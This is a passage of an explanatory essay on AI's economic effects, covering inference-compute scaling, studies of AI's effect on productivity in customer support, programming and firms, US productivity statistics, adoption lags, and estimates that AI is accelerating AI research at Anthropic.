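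Neither company's chart includes training compute. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against FLOP, which would help separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

### Spending more compute on each task

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes two ways to use inference compute. In sequential scaling, a model writes a longer chain of reasoning, in which later steps can build on earlier ones. In parallel scaling, it makes many separate attempts, and the final answer can be the most common one or the one a checker picks as best.

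Parallel scaling has simple mathematics if a reliable checker exists. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt solves it at least once in n attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, ten attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 40%, and a hundred raise it to 99%. A hypothetical test has equal numbers of four kinds of problem, which the model solves on 50%, 5%, 0.5% and 0.05% of attempts.

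| Attempts at each problem | Share of the test solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 100 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 85% |

Every tenfold increase in attempts adds between 22 and 25 percentage points. The first increase adds 22 points with nine extra attempts per problem, while the last adds 24 points with 900 extra attempts. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive the same relationship from a more general model of reasoning and note that it matches experiments, in which accuracy tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of inference compute. Returns therefore diminish steeply, but falling prices offset this. The same paper cites an estimate that the cost of a unit of inference fell by 90% in 18 months. At that rate, a user with a fixed budget could move down one row of the table every 18 months.

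Without a good checker, extra attempts can stop helping much earlier. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time, taking the most common answer from a thousand attempts will almost always give the wrong one. Extra attempts also don't help on problems the model never solves. Early language models produced so few good answers that more attempts were rarely worth the compute, which helps explain why their developers mostly used their compute for training.

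Returns to longer reasoning can also shrink quickly, judging by Epoch AI's public scores. OpenAI sells "pro" versions of some models that spend more compute on each answer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes GPT-5 Pro as a version with extended reasoning for more accurate answers. GPT-5 Pro scores 150.3 and the ordinary GPT-5 scores 150.0, while o3-pro scores 147.5 and o3 scores 147.1. These differences are well within the margin of error. The ordinary versions already reason at length, so the scores compare long reasoning with even longer reasoning. A user with a hard problem may still find the extra accuracy worth paying for.

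Inference spending could still inflate the apparent rate of progress if each new model needed a much larger budget than the last. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* looked at the cost of running models on METR's tasks and concluded that higher inference spending was probably not the main source of recent gains. Prices per token can mislead when comparing what models cost to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) points out that a reasoning model can cost less per token than an older model but more per task, because it writes so many more tokens.

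Better software around a model can also bring large gains. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in one adapted for OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz quotes these results from ARC Prize, which runs the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The model's training compute and pretraining loss were the same in both runs. The first score alone would have led readers to underestimate the model, though a setup tailored to one company's models may not help as much on other tasks.

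The most striking use of inference compute so far is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, equivalent to about a century of continuous work by a single agent. A computer checked the proof, and this kind of reliable checking makes large numbers of attempts worthwhile. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this, but if he is right, less of the credit belongs to the agents' search.

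A strong base model probably mattered as well. Pachocki says that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model whose loss was about 0.76, and gw guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra, or a model with the same pretraining, solved Navier–Stokes. To separate the base model's contribution from that of inference, OpenAI would have to give an older model the same 10,000 agents and 88 hours. Game-playing programs suggest that training and inference work best together. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined over a hundred million positions a second using hand-written rules. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which used trained networks to guide its search, mastered the more complex game of Go while examining far fewer. Its successor AlphaGo Zero still played much better with search than without it.

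These results make training compute a worse measure of capability, since one model can perform at very different levels depending on how people run it. They may make total compute a better measure, because running 10,000 agents also takes chips. If each agent used a model with 100 billion active parameters and wrote 100 tokens a second, the whole effort would have taken about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, plus whatever the agents needed to read documents and one another's work. That is around 1% of the compute needed to pretrain such a model on 10 trillion tokens. A few such efforts would add little to a company's compute use, but a hundred would take about as much compute as the training run.

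Across all users, inference already takes a large share of compute. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite reports that it accounted for 60% of Google's machine learning energy use between 2019 and 2021, and for 65% of the energy Meta used on a language model in 2022. Both figures predate reasoning models. A forecast based on chip counts includes this computation, unlike one based on training FLOP. But a chip count doesn't show whether the owner is using the chips to answer a billion easy questions or to work on one very hard problem.

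## What has AI done to productivity so far?

AI has clearly raised productivity in some jobs, but its measured effect on whole firms is small, and its effect on national economies is hard to detect. At one company, an AI assistant helped customer-support staff resolve 15% more problems an hour. Executives in four countries, surveyed around the start of 2026, estimated that AI had raised productivity at their own firms by an average of 0.29% over three years. These figures differ partly because most people still use AI for only a small share of their work. They also come from different methods and cover AI systems from different periods. Careful studies take years to finish, so the most reliable results are often about models that developers have since replaced.

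### Customer support

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents, most of them working from the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. During the study, 1,636 of them received an assistant, built on one of OpenAI's GPT models, that suggested replies and links to documentation during chats. Agents could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

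Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 chats an hour, up from 2.0 before they got it. Agents who never got it resolved 1.7. These raw averages exaggerate the effect, because the agents who got the assistant were better to begin with and would have improved with experience anyway. Only two trainers were available to introduce the assistant, so agents on the same team got it in different months. The economists could therefore compare the change in an agent's output with the change over the same months among agents who did not yet have it, adjusting for time on the job. Using this method, called difference-in-differences, they estimated the 15% gain.

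Less skilled and less experienced agents became about 30% more productive. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. The most experienced agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. The developers had trained the assistant to favour the habits of top performers, so it probably spread those habits to other agents. Agents also seem to have learned from the assistant, since even when the software was down they were more productive than before they had it.

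The study's design gives good evidence of cause and effect, but only for one company and one kind of work. The study appeared in a journal in 2025, but the company introduced the tool mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, about two years before ChatGPT. The study could not test whether a stronger model would help agents more or replace them.

A later field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), also found that AI shortened customer-service chats and raised customers' ratings. It detected no fall in the number of customers who had to contact customer service again, so it is not clear that more problems stayed solved. It also found signs that AI disrupted the best agents' work.

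Even a large gain in one job adds little to national productivity. Workers who resolve 15% more problems an hour spend about 13% less time on each. If such work took up 2% of a country's working hours (an illustrative figure), this would save about 0.26% of all hours. The saving would happen only once, and it would raise national output only if people spent the freed time on something useful.

### Programming

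The best-known experiment on programmers found that AI slowed them down. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours on average, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each one. Randomisation makes the two sets of tasks about equally hard on average, so a difference in completion time beyond what chance would produce should come from AI.

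Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists expecting a saving of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

The setting was hard for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and more than half had never used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warn that the result does not mean AI is useless to programmers elsewhere, but they explain why some earlier, more positive results are hard to generalise. One experiment found a 56% speedup on writing a very basic web server, a task that probably resembled much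 of the models' training text. Other studies counted lines of code or submitted changes, which can rise because AI writes wordier code.

METR, which ran the trial, began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The table shows both sets of results, as METR (2026) reported them.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
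|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, developers from the first trial | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates suggest a speedup, but both are also consistent with no effect. METR believes the true speedup was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back certain tasks. One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take twenty by hand. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 80% of the time on three of them and nothing on the rest. The true average saving is 24%, but if the developer withholds those three tasks, the trial will measure no saving.

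METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. And some developers now had an AI agent work on one task while they did another, which made it unclear how long either had taken. METR concluded that its data were only very weak evidence of how much AI's effect had grown, and it is redesigning the study. The problem is likely to get worse as AI improves, because the people who benefit most from AI will be the least willing to work without it for an experiment.

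Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's judgement of their own speed. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and academics, what AI had done for them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed can increase more than value because AI changes what people choose to do. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten. If the dashboard is worth only an hour of the researcher's normal work, the researcher has produced no more value than they would have in that hour without AI.

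Even the lower answers may be too high. Respondents estimated that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown among a different group of programmers. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two and judged that both had overstated their gains. The sample is also not representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

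Epoch AI looked for speedups in the public record of changes to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A small but growing share of contributors' working days produced code that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. This suggests that the gains can now be very large for some people. However, those hours are estimates from three AI models, and they don't measure the code's value. Contributors to an AI company's own coding tool may also be unusually good at using AI.

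### Firms

For a firm, what matters is whether faster work on particular tasks leads to more output per employee. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, put this question to nearly 6,000 senior executives between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran the surveys in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, and Macquarie University ran the Australian one. Across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI. But 89% of executives said it had not affected productivity over the past three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment. (In the February version of the paper, Yotzov and colleagues had given the share reporting no effect as "over 80%".)

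| Country | Firms using AI | Firms reporting no effect on productivity | Average effect on employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 91% | −0.09% |
| United Kingdom | 71% | 89% | −0.14% |
| Germany | 65% | 91% | +0.07% |
| Australia | 59% | 79% | +0.32% |

Australian firms were the least likely to use AI but reported the largest average productivity gain, 0.49%, compared with 0.24% to 0.29% in the other countries. This suggests that the share of firms using AI is a poor guide to how much they gain from it, but this is weak evidence because the Australian sample had only 602 firms.

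Part of the reason is that a firm can count as "using AI" while using it very little. Yotzov and colleagues counted a firm as a user if it had adopted any item on a list that ranged from text generation to robotics. They note that a US Census Bureau survey with different questions found only 18% of businesses using AI in December 2025. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% did not use it at all. American employees who answered a similar survey averaged about 1.8 hours.

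Light use largely explains how the customer-support study can be consistent with the small effects on firms. If AI raises a worker's output by 15% during 1.8 hours of a 40-hour week, the gain is worth about 16 minutes, or 0.7% of the week. Even doubling output during those hours would add only 4.5%. A gain of 0.7% is close enough to the reported 0.29% that the two kinds of evidence need not conflict, especially since people used AI less earlier in the three years.

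The 0.29% figure is rough. Executives chose from five categories, and the researchers counted every gain below 5% as 2.5% and every larger gain as 7.5%. An executive whose firm had gained half a percent might well have chosen "no impact". The executives have forecast their own firms' sales and staff numbers well, but that does not show they can tell what sales would have been without AI. The developers in METR's first trial got even the direction of AI's effect wrong. Executives could overestimate the effect because they believe the hype about AI, or underestimate it because they don't notice what their staff do with it. They expected larger gains, averaging 1.4% over the next three years.

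*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, such as accounting, teaching and software development. It linked their answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. Two years after the release, it found no average effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. The same was true of workers who used chatbots every day or said they saved a lot of time.

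This result is better evidence about jobs and pay than about productivity. If an accountant finishes one report sooner and starts another, the employer gets more work done, but the accountant's hours and pay may stay the same. In the survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. The economists could not check whether firms produced more, because their data on firms' revenue ended in 2022. Their findings are therefore compatible with a productivity gain that had not yet raised pay or shortened hours.

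The study also found that employment of early-career workers fell in AI-exposed occupations in Denmark, as it had in the United States. The decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not, so adoption by employers does not seem to have caused it. The records stop in December 2024, before AI agents became common, and later tools could have had a different effect.

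Workers used AI much more when their employers supported it. Where employers encouraged the use of chatbots, supplied them and trained staff, 93% of workers had used one at work and 28% used one daily, compared with about 40% and 7% where employers did none of this. Firms that support AI may also employ people who are keener on it, so this support may not explain the whole gap.

### The American economy

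The Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) also found that AI's effects on US productivity growth appear small so far, and its effects on the labour market small and mixed. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but Carollo, Crane and colleagues, who wrote the paper, think the pickup mostly reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They did most of the analysis in June 2026.

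Later figures look stronger at first sight. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in that quarter. dpa-AFX's *U.S. Labor Productivity Surges More Than Expected In Q3* (2026) reports that this beat forecasts. The annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace continued for a whole year, so the actual rise over the three months was about 0.9%. In manufacturing, the annual rate was only 0.3%.

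Productivity grew 2.1% over the year to that quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. This implies that growth in the other three quarters averaged an annual rate of only about 1.6%. The table shows how much the growth rate depends on the period chosen.

| Period | Growth in US output per hour, annual rate |
|---|---|
| 2005–15 | about 1.3% |
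| Current business cycle, to the end of 2025 | 2.2% |
| Early 2023 to third quarter of 2025 | 2.7% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 3.6% |

The best case for optimism rests on the 2.7% productivity growth rate that Batten calculates in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, about twice the rate of 2005–15. The pickup began within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 but left output unchanged. Together with the first figures for the fourth quarter of 2025, this raised estimated productivity growth over the business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. Carollo and colleagues themselves think AI will probably eventually have large and lasting effects on productivity.

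It is hard to credit much of the pickup to AI, though. Growth of 2.7% a year instead of 1.3% from early 2023 to the third quarter of 2025 would have left output per hour about 3.8% higher. American executives attributed a gain of less than 0.3% to AI over roughly the same period. For AI to explain the whole pickup, the executives would have to have missed more than 90% of its effect.

The timing also fits poorly with AI being the main cause. The Census Bureau survey found that only about 5% of businesses used AI in February 2024, a year after productivity growth had picked up. If AI had been the main cause, growth should have sped up as more firms adopted it and models improved, but the latest year's 2.1% is below the average since early 2023. AI's contribution could still have risen in 2026 while other sources of growth faded. The national figures can't rule this out, because they record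 only total productivity growth.

They are also too imprecise to show a small effect. A gain of 0.29% over three years is about 0.1 percentage points a year. The March revisions and one new quarter of data together changed average growth over the whole business cycle by twice that amount. Single quarters are even less informative. Statisticians first estimated growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 4.9% and later raised it to 5.2%, but growth was much slower in the following quarters.

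### The data-centre boom

AI's clearest effect on the American economy so far is the money companies spend on building it. Carollo and colleagues report that investment in data centres has risen sharply, pushing up the prices of inputs such as memory chips enough to add to overall inflation. This spending can raise GDP well before anyone becomes more productive by using AI.

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, of which $6 billion goes on imported chips and $4 billion on American builders and suppliers. The national accounts record $10 billion of investment, then subtract the $6 billion spent on chips because other countries produced them. GDP rises by $4 billion, but producing that $4 billion also took hours of work. If the builders and suppliers produce about as much per hour as the average worker, output and hours rise in the same proportion, and output per hour doesn't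 change. If they would otherwise have been building offices, GDP barely changes either.

Building data centres can temporarily lower measured total factor productivity, because statisticians may count the chips as productive capital before the building has power or customers. If new data centres add 0.5% to a country's capital stock and capital earns a third of national income, output should rise by about 0.17% under standard growth accounting. Until the data centres are in use, that output is missing, so measured growth in total factor productivity is about 0.17 percentage points too low.

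Once a data centre is running, a small staff can sell a great deal of computing, so output per hour in the computing industry rises, as it did among computer makers in the late 1990s. But a bank that rents the computing becomes more productive only if it gets more done as a result. A forecaster who sees chip sales and GDP rising together may mistake spending on AI for the benefit of using it.

### What the statistics miss

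Official figures leave out some of AI's benefits. Yotzov and colleagues cite research suggesting that about half of people's AI use is unrelated to work. Someone who uses a free chatbot to understand a medical letter or plan a holiday may benefit considerably, but the benefit isn't counted in GDP because nothing was sold. Some benefits of using AI at work also go to people outside the firm. In the customer-support study, chats were several minutes shorter on average with the AI assistant, which also saved customers time, but statisticians don't put a value on that time.

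Free AI can even reduce measured output. Yotzov and colleagues also cite a study that found ChatGPT lowered demand for freelance writing and translation by 20 to 50%. If a customer used to pay a translator $100 and now gets an adequate translation for free, the customer is better off by up to $100, but measured GDP falls by $100, at least until the customer spends the money on something else and the translator finds other work.

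The median respondent to METR's survey would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, which gives a rough idea of how much they value the tools. METR considers this weak evidence. It used an AI model to estimate the salaries, some people offered more than their entire pay, and an employee's answer may not reflect the value that goes to the employer. The survey also covered technical workers who use AI heavily, so it doesn't show what the average person would give up.

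Changes in quality also make productivity hard to measure. Carollo and colleagues observe that software prices have risen, and suggest that new AI features may be part of the reason. Suppose a subscription goes from $20 to $24 a month when the maker adds an AI assistant. Measured real output stays the same if statisticians treat the whole increase as inflation, but rises by 20% if they judge that the assistant is worth the extra $4. Quality can also fall without being counted. In the customer-support study, the best agents gave slightly worse service with the AI assistant, which a count of problems resolved per hour would not have shown.

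Firms may also be making intangible investments that never appear in their accounts, as the J-curve predicts. Humlum and Vestergaard found direct signs of this. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking AI output, writing rules for its use or fitting it into existing work. Some of this work should raise productivity later, but the rest, such as routine checking, may be a running cost. The survey doesn't show how much this reorganisation is worth.

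These omissions mean that AI has probably done more good than the productivity figures show, but they are weaker evidence of an unmeasured productivity boom. Statisticians also missed much of the value of the free search engines, maps and video calls that people had before chatbots existed. The omissions could hide an acceleration only if the uncounted benefits were growing faster than they did before. Even a perfect count of free benefits to consumers would measure a gain in welfare, not in firms' efficiency.

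### Revenue as a faster gauge

Demand for AI affects AI companies' sales much sooner than it affects national productivity. Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), which cites a securities filing. Over roughly the same year, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold by Epoch AI's estimate, and American output per hour grew by 2.1%. Growth in compute was therefore a poor guide to growth in either this company's sales or national productivity.

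Revenue is better evidence of use than a count of chips because it reflects what customers are willing to pay. Fortune reports that revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter and about 47% in the third, which implies that it was only about $4.7 billion in the first. Sales more than tripled after the executives answered their survey, and the Danish data end more than a year before that survey. If customers' use grew at a similar rate, AI's effect on firms in late 2026 could be well above what those studies found.

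But customers may pay for AI without becoming more productive. Some are experimenting, and others overestimate what they gain. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster, so they would have had reason to pay for tools that were slowing them down. One company's sales can also grow because it takes customers from rivals. If a start-up buys access to a model and resells it inside its own product, adding the two companies' revenue counts part of the service twice.

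A company's revenue is larger than its contribution to GDP, which counts only its sales minus what it buys from other firms. Anthropic, for example, spends heavily on computing, and it blamed its $567 million operating loss in the quarter mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. But revenue can also understate the benefit of AI. Free users bring in no subscription income, and if the price of a task falls by 90%, customers can do ten times as much for the same money.

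Anthropic's annualized sales rose by about $62 billion over the year, which allows a rough estimate of AI's effect on productivity. If all the customers were American and each extra dollar they spent led to two dollars of extra output, with no change in hours worked, the gain would be about $125 billion, or 0.4% of American GDP. That would be about a fifth of the year's productivity growth. Foreign customers and wasted spending would make the true figure smaller, while other AI companies' sales would make it larger. An effect of this size would matter a lot if it were repeated every year, but in a single year's national statistics it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations and revisions.

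## Will AI repeat the slow pattern of earlier technologies?

AI has reached individual users faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Whether it will also change the economy faster depends on what held earlier technologies back. Some of those delays are gone, since a law firm can try a chatbot without waiting for new cables to be installed. But professional rules, liability and the habits of large organisations can still slow adoption, and these vary a lot between industries.

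### The case for a long lag

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They compare AI to electricity and expect its largest economic effects to take decades. They distinguish invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products that use those methods) and adoption. Their later writing splits adoption into individuals learning to use a product and organisations or laws changing to suit it (adaptation). Narayanan's slides give an example in which the language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to write simple apps, and adaptation might eventually mean software that is different for every user.

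Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a better model does little to remove those on the later stages. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives two examples. Hardly anyone used "thinking" models in the first year after their release, and use rose sharply only when the product changed and GPT-5 began switching to them automatically. Institutions have delayed the modernisation of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

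Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their thesis can look almost like a tautology. They say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it, because the thesis concerns what happens after a model exists. Only evidence about adoption can therefore test it. Narayanan later said in a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, causes a break from past patterns.

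Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang made a similar case in 2023, in The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*. Their technical arguments have held up poorly. According to an industry analysis they cited, another tenfold increase in compute was impractical, but at the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates, developers would have needed only about a year and a half for that. Their social arguments have held up better because they don't depend on what models can do. Train drivers on the London Underground, for example, earned close to twice the national median wage, although the technology to replace at least part of their work had existed for decades. Ramani and Wang also noted that AI can create work. An opponent of a new building can use it to generate a 1,000-page objection in five minutes, which a planning officer then has to answer.

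In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about countries. He argues that a general-purpose technology most benefits the country that spreads it widely, which may not be the country that leads the newest industry. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead economically by using machine tools across its manufacturing, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. If AI follows this pattern, the country with the most chips could gain less than one with more people who can fit AI into everyday business systems such as payroll.

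### How small could the gains be?

The economist Daron Acemoglu put a number on the pessimistic view in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which estimates that AI will raise American total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. The calculation is

gain = share of work exposed to AI × share of that work worth automating × saving in cost

Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect about 20% of work and that firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of that within ten years. Experiments suggested that AI cut labour costs by 27% on average. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the work, so total costs fell by about 14.4%. Multiplying 20%, 23% and 14.4% gives an overall cost saving of 0.66%.

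The formula works well for modest savings, so the dispute is about the inputs, which describe the AI of about 2023. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which firms often have to adapt separately for each use, whereas one language model can do many jobs. If firms automated 60% of the exposed work and saved 30% of its cost, the gain would be about 3.6%, more than five times Acemoglu's estimate. Acemoglu also left out scientific discoveries AI might bring, because he judged they would matter little within ten years.

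The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported an average productivity gain of 0.29% over the past three years and expected 1.4% over the next three. They were probably thinking of output per employee, which can rise more than total factor productivity, and they may be too optimistic. But if they are even roughly right, Acemoglu's ten-year ceiling is too low.

### Having used AI and using it heavily

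In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming compared AI's spread with that of earlier technologies, counting from each one's first mass-market product. Nearly 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI about two years after ChatGPT's release. Only about 20% used the internet two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and about 20% used a personal computer three years after IBM's first model.

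Cost explains much of the difference. IBM's first PC cost more than $1,500 in 1981, while anyone with a phone could use ChatGPT for free. AI also spread over devices and networks that had taken decades to build. This is a reason to expect a shorter lag, but it shortens only the time needed to get the technology to people.

The "nearly 40%" figure counts someone who used generative AI once the same as someone who works with it all day, and most people in the survey used it lightly. Only 23% of workers had used it for their job in the previous week, and 9% used it every working day. Workers used it during at most about 5% of all working hours. They had adopted it at work about as fast as workers had adopted the PC.

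Some people now use AI heavily. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, while American employees reported an average of 1.8 hours a week with AI in general. Claude Code users chose a specialist tool, so they don't represent programmers as a whole. But if AI doubled what someone produced while using it, 20 hours of use in a 40-hour week would raise their weekly output by 50%, while 1.8 hours would raise it by 4.5%. Hours of use are therefore a better early sign of economic impact than the number of users.

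### Can AI remove the obstacles in its own way?

People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI agent can do some of the reorganisation that its use requires, such as rewriting old software, drafting new procedures and moving records between systems. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) sees no reason why AI could not learn any given human task, including managing other AIs, because developers can pay people to record themselves at work and train models on the recordings. If that is right, reorganisation, the slow part of adoption, would speed up as AI improves.

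Experience so far only partly supports the idea that AI can do the work of fitting itself into organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor note that OpenAI has sent its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere fit AI into their work. OpenAI would have had less reason to send them if its models could do this themselves. Much of the work of reorganising is also getting people to agree. An AI agent can draft new duties for nurses in seconds, but the hospital, the union and the regulator still have to accept them.

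AI could spread through new firms without waiting for established ones to change. A start-up has no old procedures to protect, much as a new factory in the 1920s had no line shafts to remove. McElheran and colleagues found that the later gains from industrial AI came mainly at younger plants. But new firms start small. If firms built around AI had 1% of an industry's sales and their share grew by 50% a year, they would need almost ten years to reach half. That is much faster than electrification but too slow to transform an industry within one or two generations of models. In licensed fields such as health care, new firms also need the same licences as established ones.

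### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI laboratories are also firms that use AI, and they have unusually strong reasons to use it well. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to assess how much AI was speeding up its research and development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

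Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

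METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so a forecaster who tracked only Anthropic's compute would have missed it. METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. But METR also reports that AI cannot yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

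Outsiders cannot check the central judgement. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR says much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One assessor had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the assessor's work.

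Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Anthropic thought its own estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

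If overall progress has doubled, researchers must have sped up by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If training compute and better algorithms each accounted for half of past progress, and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a model of research close to the one Tadepalli used, but gives labour and research compute equal weight. Progress in algorithms then rises with the square root of labour, so tripling its speed with the same compute requires nine times the labour. Cotra puts the speed-up in labour at 4 to 9 times, then raises the estimate to about 10 because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

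Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Each step also magnifies any error in the one before. If the true speed-up were 1.4, algorithms would have to improve 1.8 times as fast, which would take about 3.2 times as much labour, instead of 9 times as much.

Measuring code output gives a separate estimate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers merge about eight times as much code as they did in earlier years, but warns that this overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the increase still implies more than twice as much research per person if the code is as good and concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and AI's tendency to write verbose code is a good reason to doubt that this condition holds.

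Researchers differ on whether AI will keep accelerating its own development. Cotra notes that a simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are more doubtful. They see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones such as choosing a research question. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected them. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, and at the current pace of progress the result may soon change.

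Faster research makes an AI capability arrive sooner, but it doesn't necessarily shorten the time industries take to adopt it. Suppose that AI good enough to handle a clinic's diagnoses is six years away at the old pace of research, and that hospitals then need ten years to adapt to it. Doubling the pace of research cuts the total from sixteen years to thirteen. For most industries, the time needed to adapt matters more than how soon the capability arrives.

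### Medicine and software

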